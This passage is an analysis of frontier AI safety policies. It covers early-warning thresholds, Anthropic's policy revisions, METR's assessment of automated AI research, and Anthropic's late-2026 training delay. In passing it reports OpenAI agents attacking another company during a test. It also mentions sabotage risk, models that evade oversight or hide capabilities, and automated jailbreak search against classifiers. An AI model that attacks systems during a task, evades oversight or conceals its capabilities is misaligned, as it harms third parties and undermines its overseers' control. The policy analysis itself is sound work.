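A danger that is on the list can still arrive before its safeguards are ready. Developers try to prevent this by setting an early-warning trigger some distance below the dangerous level. The distance they need depends on how fast their models are improving, how often they test, how accurate the tests are and how long the safeguards take to prepare.

### How early is early enough?

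Suppose researchers could measure a dangerous capability on a single scale, which nobody can do yet, and a model became dangerous at 100 points. A developer's best model gains 1 point a month. The safeguards take 6 months to prepare, staff test the model every 3 months, and a test score may be up to 2 points too low.

The developer has to plan for the unluckiest sequence. One test gives a reading just under the trigger, so nobody acts, although the model is really 2 points higher. By the next test, 3 months later, the model has gained 3 more points. This test sets off the trigger and staff start work on the safeguards, but during those 6 months the model gains another 6 points. Capability can therefore end up 11 points above the trigger before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger can sit no higher than 89:

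100 − 1 × (6 + 3) − 2 = 89

If progress doubles to 2 points a month, the same nine months use up 18 points instead of 9:

100 − 2 × (6 + 3) − 2 = 80

If the developer leaves its trigger at 89, the model may be at 91 when the first test misses it. The model reaches 100 after 4.5 months, but the safeguards are ready only after nine, which is 4.5 months too late. A trigger's margin limits how early it can give warning, and the same margin gives half as much time when progress is twice as fast.

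The developer can remedy this by lowering the trigger, testing more often, improving its tests, or finishing the safeguards before it needs them.

| Progress | What the developer changes | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | Nothing | 89 |
| 2 points a month | Nothing | 80 |
| 2 points a month | Its tests become perfectly accurate | 82 |
| 2 points a month | It tests every month | 84 |
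| 2 points a month | It has the safeguards ready in advance | 92 |

On these invented numbers, preparing early is worth more than perfect tests and monthly testing combined.

Anthropic's first policy contained a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer measured in effective compute. Version 3.4 of the policy gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, so that effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five months.

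Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. It asked its testers for informal estimates of future improvement instead. In the same revision, it allowed six months of accumulated fine-tuning improvements between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. In the example, three more months between tests would reduce the margin by 3 points at the slower speed, and even perfect accuracy would restore only 2. But real tests can be wrong by much more than 2 points, in which case a slower, better test may be worth the wait.

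### Biological weapons: acting without proof

Anthropic's measurements of biological weapons risk had large errors. The company had expected a model either to reach a threshold or to fall short of it, but by February 2026 it was describing a "zone of ambiguity" between the two. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either.

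Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported an extensive wet-lab trial, one involving practical laboratory work. The results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. On the invented scale, a year-long study would describe a model 12 points behind the current one, or 24 points if progress were twice as fast. Such a trial is too slow to serve as the trigger, but it can show how well the quick tests predict real laboratory work, which would make later readings more useful.

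Anthropic had already acted without such evidence in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. This is the best result on timing that any if-then commitment has produced. If the model needed the safeguards, they were in place in time, and Anthropic later judged their cost to the company reasonable. By September 2026 Anthropic no longer had to rely on precaution, because its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, had concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. If Anthropic had waited for that conclusion, people could have used several generations of its models without the stricter protections.

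The early warning worked for Anthropic's own safeguards but did very little to alert the rest of the industry. A company that activates safeguards because it is unsure has little evidence to use in pressing other developers and governments to act, and Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for wider action.

An activation date also does not prove that every safeguard is working. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026 and revised its earlier, more favourable assessment of the risk. The danger was probably limited because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, but the company had overestimated its protection for months.

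The next biological threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in May 2026 and judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. It came to the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

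Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked what score would have changed the decision, and doubted that this method would catch a dangerous model in advance. Unless a company has decided which result would count as dangerous, nobody can tell whether 8.4 days or 15 is close to it.

### The moving threshold for automated AI research

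Unlike the other hazards, automated AI research could change how quickly they all arrive. In the worked example, it could raise the rate from 1 point a month to 2. A late warning about it would therefore make the other early-warning triggers late too.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "the rate of effective scaling". Both levels remained in the policy that governed the May 2025 activation. The lower level worked as an early warning for the upper, since a company could presumably replace its junior researchers before it could double its rate of progress.

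The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised how it applied this threshold in April and again in July. The current wording, in version 3.4, has no separate level for entry-level work. Anthropic now considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

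- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest sustained rate it recorded before AI gave such help. A sustained rate is one that lasts for at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

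Doubling here means achieving in one year the results that would previously have taken two. Making researchers twice as productive may not be enough, because they still have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

The words "or expect" make this a forecast-based trigger, like the flood forecasts that released money in Bangladesh. They let Anthropic act before the acceleration happens, which for the defenders is the threshold's strongest feature. But the clause does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must come. Read literally, it would cover a company that expects progress to double in ten years, and in practice it lets the company decide when the threshold has been met. The Thames planners avoided this problem by working back from the year they would need a new barrier. An equivalent clause would specify a probability and a period at least as long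 as the safeguards take to prepare.

In the July revision, Anthropic addressed a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up and the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since there would be a good argument that the trend would continue. That is reasonable given the threshold's stated purpose, which is to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", when AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. But it also makes the threshold harder to reach in this case, at a time when the company was getting closer to it. The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report.

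An earlier change was a clearer retreat. Anthropic's first policy made the ability to survive and replicate without human help a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation, because it had decided that the abilities it first described did not warrant ASL-3. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects similar changes from any leading developer. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he thinks the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically had not. On his account, the company's judgment at the time matters more than the written threshold.

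### Had Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic and METR gave several answers to this question between August and November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered models as they stood on 15 July. METR, which had access to private data, examined the same models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also published two system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release, and an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

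| Date in 2026 | Who and where | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, risk report | AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. |
| 1 September | Anthropic, card for Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on AI research was in line with current trends. |
| 5 November | METR, review of the risk report | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. |
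| 9 November | Anthropic, card for Mythos 5.2 | The model did not trigger the threshold. |
| 10 November | Anthropic, amended S-1 | The company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. |

The public could not have worked out in August how close Anthropic was to doubling the pace of its research with AI. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reported the company's statement that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a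 factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule for precautionary activation, that sentence alone would have been enough to activate the trigger, because a company that thinks it may plausibly be over the threshold cannot show that it is sufficiently far below it. In version 3.4, however, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that one of the two cases applies, so the company can carry on while it is uncertain. This is a large change in how the trigger works, and a reader who compared only the definitions of the threshold could miss it.

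The uncertainty was real because the tests were failing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that the company's best task-based tests had become saturated, meaning that its models scored too well for the tests to distinguish one model from a better one. Anthropic had already faced this problem in its February report, which, according to METR, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the company's models had saturated most of the tests of their ability to work autonomously. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

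Surveys are a poor replacement. In February, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and a later survey about a stronger model, Claude Mythos, gave an average estimate of four times. Todd doubts the size of these figures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, partly because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He cites an outside estimate of about 1.6 times. By October, staff estimated in informal polls that they were working about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. None of these figures measures the rate of progress that the threshold refers to.

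METR made the most thorough attempt to measure how fast models are improving. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One analysis, using a composite of many benchmarks, gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

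The second condition, that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, is easier to meet. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the increase by October. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and nobody credited that to automated research. Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. METR agreed that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. But the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and this alternative does not make it implausible.

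METR's central estimates still leave the first condition in doubt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7. Progress would then satisfy the comparison with the past but would be less than double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. This may be why the company relied on expectations in its filing. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same evidence less strictly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed".

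The card of 9 November and the filing of the next day can be reconciled, though they look contradictory and Mowshowitz objected strongly to the card. The card assessed one model, while the filing covered future models and the company's overall progress. In a contribution to the card, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which bears on the first of the policy's two cases but has little bearing on the second. METR had also written its observations on 23 September, before it finished its larger study. Still, anyone who looked for the answer in the card, where developers usually report on their thresholds, would have got the wrong one.

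### Anticipation or waiting?

Defenders can point out that the threshold did what an early-warning trigger should do. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, even though METR thought those models might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic then declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for the acceleration to be indisputable. It did so under the wording it had revised in July, so the revision did not prevent that conclusion. A calculative organisation, as Hudson describes it, would have waited for the figure to pass 2.

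Critics have the better argument about timing. If METR is right that the July models may already have qualified, the declaration could have come almost four months late. At 2 points a month on the invented scale, a four-month delay uses up 8 points of margin, nearly the whole difference between a trigger at 89 and one at 80. Outsiders also could not check the timing themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He concluded that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

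Whether the warning comes in time also depends on how long the safeguards take to build. For biological weapons, Anthropic knew which safeguards it had to build and had finished them by the time it needed them. Its plans for automated research include "moonshot" projects to achieve unprecedented levels of security, which have no predictable completion date. The policy recommends that the whole industry be able to withstand attackers backed by leading states, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. Without a predictable completion date, the 6 months in the worked example becomes an unknown number, and nobody can say where the trigger should have been, even with a perfectly accurate test.

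The declaration also matters for the other thresholds. If Anthropic expects progress to double, it should also widen its margin for CB-2, either by setting an earlier trigger or by preparing safeguards sooner. Its reporting schedule partly adjusts to faster progress, because it must publish an additional analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. But its regular risk reports are due every three to six months, regardless of the speed of progress.

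### Early warning at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced the same ambiguity in 2025, OpenAI about biology and Google DeepMind about cyberattacks. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, it applied the safeguards for "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier. Google DeepMind has an alert threshold below each critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

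Crossing an alert threshold commits the company to prepare before anyone has to argue about whether the danger has arrived. Google DeepMind extended the idea in April 2026 with a lower warning level for models that can evade basic oversight. But a fixed alert level depends on an assumed speed of progress, as the trigger at 89 did, so the company has to adjust it when that speed changes.

OpenAI's rule for models still in development depended on forecasts instead. A forecast can extend further ahead than a fixed margin, but it gives no warning when it is too low, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. A company could protect itself by using both methods and acting on whichever gave the earlier date.

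Neither method would have been enough in that case unless the developer also had the relevant safeguards working before the test began. The worked example assumes that a model does no harm while staff are measuring it, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during the test.

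## Does binding oneself in advance produce caution?

Even a timely warning achieves nothing if the company finds a reason to carry on. Defenders of if-then commitments expect a public promise to make carrying on harder, because staff have to prepare to keep it and managers would be embarrassed to break it. Karnofsky gives the fullest evidence on whether this works, reporting both successes and failures at Anthropic.

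Karnofsky has a stake in the answer. He wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy in 2026. Critics have also raised his family's financial interest in the company. He promoted the idea behind the old policy and then spent a year pushing to change it, so his accounts of its achievements and its faults both support positions he has taken. But he saw how staff used the policy day to day, which the published text doesn't show.

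### What the old policy got people to do

Karnofsky's best example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. He believes the company's protections against chemical and biological misuse are stronger than they would have been without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block dangerous answers largely because the policy had created pressure for them.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep them cheap and fast, and adapt those systems whenever a classifier changed. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, decided which customers to exempt, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and they did not all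 agree about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of the departments to keep them working towards it. Karnofsky thinks that without this, only some teams would have taken the work seriously, and the protection would have been weak because it depended on all of them.

The written report on the ASL-3 safeguards helped too. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting the information in one place let the company see where its defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. People could still weaken a safeguard, but they had to justify doing so.

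In Hudson's calculative companies, people write procedures and seldom check whether anyone uses them. Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy changed what people in many departments did. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy, and OpenAI can't serve as a comparison because it applied similar safeguards two months later under its own framework. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received. The coordination had gaps too. Anthropic discovered that its classifiers had been off for contractors for 11 months.

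Karnofsky considers the results on security mixed. The policy pushed Anthropic to expand its security work and to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He thinks the limit was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees, and Karnofsky believes the company could probably have met that lower standard even without the data limits. Anthropic chose the lower standard in May 2025, the same month it had to comply.

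### Distant targets and unwelcome findings

The policy worked less well for more distant dangers. Staff generally understood its higher levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its work so heavily that the effect would be similar.

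The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste their effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a target forces useful work only if it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running, where people go faster when trying to beat their own record than when trying to beat the world record.

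Defenders of if-then commitments wanted them made early mainly for safeguards that take years to build. In Karnofsky's experience, though, the commitments worked best on safeguards that were already within reach, which is a problem for the defenders' case.

The policy also gave people a motive to avoid bad news, because Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause if it had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions, though he was one of the people advising it. Gunningham and Sinclair found a similar effect in the Australian mines, where workers who feared punishment reported fewer incidents.

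On 10 February 2026, in the last weeks of its old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to present an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful aims of its own.

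Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that lacked this threshold. The report was a real precaution, written because the company did not want to rely only on a doubtful finding. But the old policy required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a finding the company itself could barely support.

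Karnofsky also warns of Goodharting, which means satisfying a measure while losing what it was meant to track. People who have to build a safeguard they think is unreasonable may look for the easiest way to comply, as the miners did when they filled in a week's safety cards at home. He presents this as a danger of rigid rules, not as something he saw happen at Anthropic.

### What changed in version 3.0

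Anthropic described version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. As GovAI explains, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

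| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A requirement for future models | A recommendation to the industry |
| Automated AI research | An affirmative case at the lower threshold | Work on the relevant Roadmap goals |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least the same safeguards |
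| Public reporting | Mainly about individual models | A Risk Report on all relevant models every three to six months |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for replacing its old policy. The first was that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. The second was that the policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, which could mislead the public about the risk.

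Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that has more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable.

The new documents are meant to make up for some of what Anthropic dropped. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals with target dates, but says they are not hard commitments. In the Risk Reports, it must assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is continuing. If it justifies a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the existing risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board,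 must approve the report.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and listed ways the argument might be wrong. One was that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed. Critics can dispute claims like these one by one, which is difficult when a company says only that a model is below a threshold. But an outside reviewer has to examine the report only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has also redacted the report heavily. Otherwise, as GovAI points out, the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

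### Was the old policy a promise?

Many critics thought the if-then structure was the whole point of the policy. They could accept changes to the tests and safeguards as Anthropic learned more, but they had not expected it to drop its promise to pause. Some had relied on that promise when choosing jobs or deciding how far to trust the company. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so he could hear the Sirens safely. Ulysses had also ordered his crew to ignore him if he asked to be released, but nobody at Anthropic had orders to refuse if the company wanted to drop its promise.

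Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, even if it kept all its promises. The company had promised to make a good argument for each decision, but it would also judge whether the argument was good.

Karnofsky answers that he never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose of these policies, and that his earlier writing recommended escape clauses. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for letting people believe it had bound itself more tightly than it had.

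The history of Anthropic's escape clause supports the critics on one point. According to GovAI, the original policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Even then, Anthropic would have had to press the US government to act. Readers in 2023 therefore had good reason to see the policy as close to binding. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy without announcing that a competitor had met the clause's condition.

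Karnofsky's stronger argument is that a rigid promise would probably have forced Anthropic to pause before it could convince anyone else of the danger, because tests left the risk ambiguous. He thinks this would have made the company look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit staff. In his view, a lone pause might still be right one day, but he doubts he could write down the conditions in advance, because they would depend on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing.

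If he is right, the objection applies to more than Anthropic's policy. An if-then commitment requires people to know beforehand which facts their decision should depend on. Laboratory tests can establish some of those facts, but they can't establish how governments and competitors will respond if a company stops.

He also denies that the company can change its policy whenever it likes, because the revision took about a year of hard work. That work is an obstacle, but its strength depends on how patient the people who want the change are. A critic can fairly reply that a promise that can be removed in a year offers little protection against a danger that may be two years away.

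GovAI's analysts first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but later viewed it more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued the new reports. But they still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other developers would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They suggested commitments Anthropic could have made on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

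### How the Roadmap goals have fared

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of goals it has completed or dropped. This makes the record unusually easy to check, although Anthropic itself judges whether it has met its goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
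| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Launched two |
| Study of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

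The search for jailbreaks is the clearest success. In February, Anthropic said it would compare its automated method with the findings of the hundreds of people who try to break its classifiers for a reward. It ran the comparison on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants took weeks or months. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success and finished almost three months early, so the target was ambitious but achievable, as Karnofsky recommends.

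The postponed study is harder to judge. Anthropic delayed it to focus on improving security across the company, dull work that Karnofsky thought the old policy had neglected. That seems a sensible use of the new flexibility. The company later reported that it had built prototypes of its systems under extreme security but had done little on the physical controls it had also planned to simulate. The study also produced a list of the controls that would be needed. The other "moonshot" can check that an answer came from the right model, but neither project has yet protected the weights from a determined state.

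The goal on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how the model should behave, fared worst. Anthropic had planned to check its training data regularly for serious conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. This is weak evidence that the data were sound, because the check was designed to find only conflicts that Claude could detect. Anthropic also tested its arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended.

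Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, which left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment. It said it would think about which goals would be most effective. It had earlier dropped the idea of a follow-up goal on data retention, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish that work. Both explanations may be correct, but they also show how easily a company can remove a goal it set for itself when the only penalty is embarrassment.

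### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its ability to hack computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools.

Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required the restriction. It had never set a formal threshold for cyber operations, only listed them as a capability under "active assessment", and the company removed even that reference in version 3.0, about six weeks before it held the model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect on 2 April, clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that the company remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic said that neither clarification significantly changed the policy's substance.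 The remaining commitments concerned chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, and none required the company to withhold a model from the public because it was good at hacking.

The list, which the company had just shortened, therefore did not produce this caution. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In effect, the company had followed an unwritten if-then rule by withholding a capability until it had protections for it. Outsiders had not seen such a rule, so they could not check whether the protections met the standard the company had in mind in April.

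Caution of this kind can also be good for business. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, calls Anthropic the industry's "self-appointed safety leader", and a company with that reputation benefits from being seen to be careful. This does not make the restriction less useful, but it is a reason not to expect the same restraint when caution would hurt the company and nobody would notice it.

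### The delay of November 2026

The measures that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November took more time and staff. The company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety-related work. Even if they returned after six weeks, that would be more than 600 person-weeks of work.

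Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after it trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, staff may not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company has paused the release of new advanced models to the general public until its safety and security measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Models already on sale remain available.

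Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold may have caused the delay, but the published documents give no sign that it required one. According to GovAI, version 3.0 committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap once it met this threshold. The Roadmap of 19 October has goals for better security, closer monitoring of AI development and automated investigation of attacks. It does not include a delay in training, a waiting period or a pause in releases.

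In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, but the current version was still *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July.

The policy may still have contributed to the delay. The security work that the delay allows would help Anthropic meet a Roadmap goal due in July 2027. The company had also already promised to publish, by mid-January, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or its reasons for not making one. People who had spent years preparing for thresholds may also have found it easier to slow down. But alignment was one of Amodei's two main reasons for the delay, and the Roadmap had had no dated alignment goal for six weeks.

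Amodei emphasises that Anthropic's delay did not follow a safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI held back training that autumn after its agents had attacked another company, a response Hudson would call reactive. Hudson expects a proactive organisation to act before anything goes wrong, and by Amodei's account Anthropic did. However, that account comes from the company itself, and by then everyone in the industry had seen what happened at OpenAI.

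In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not expect a policy like this to make any frontier developer slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic's delay does not clearly prove him wrong. The company did slow down on its own, but apparently not because its policy required it to, and people disagree about whether the delay is significant.

### How much time the delays buy

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This comparison measures how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, but not how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive.

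The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate the second figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

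The waiting period could have more effect if Anthropic maintained it. Lifland's estimates assume that developers apply it the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

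These are medians from very wide distributions, and they depend on a model of how AI research speeds itself up. For the longer wait, the project also generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A short rule that applies to every new model may delay danger more than one long pause in pretraining, and this comparison is more reliable than the exact numbers. Lifland also sees value in Anthropic practising the technique before anyone has to rely on it.

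The estimates do not show whether the pretraining delay was worthwhile, because postponing the model was not its only purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been useful even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Anyone who stole the weights could strip the model's safeguards.

Others questioned whether anything had stopped. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would probably expose a sham. A third pointed to the reassigned staff, which is the better answer, because a company that only wanted to present a routine gap in pretraining as a pause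 would have no reason to move 100 people.

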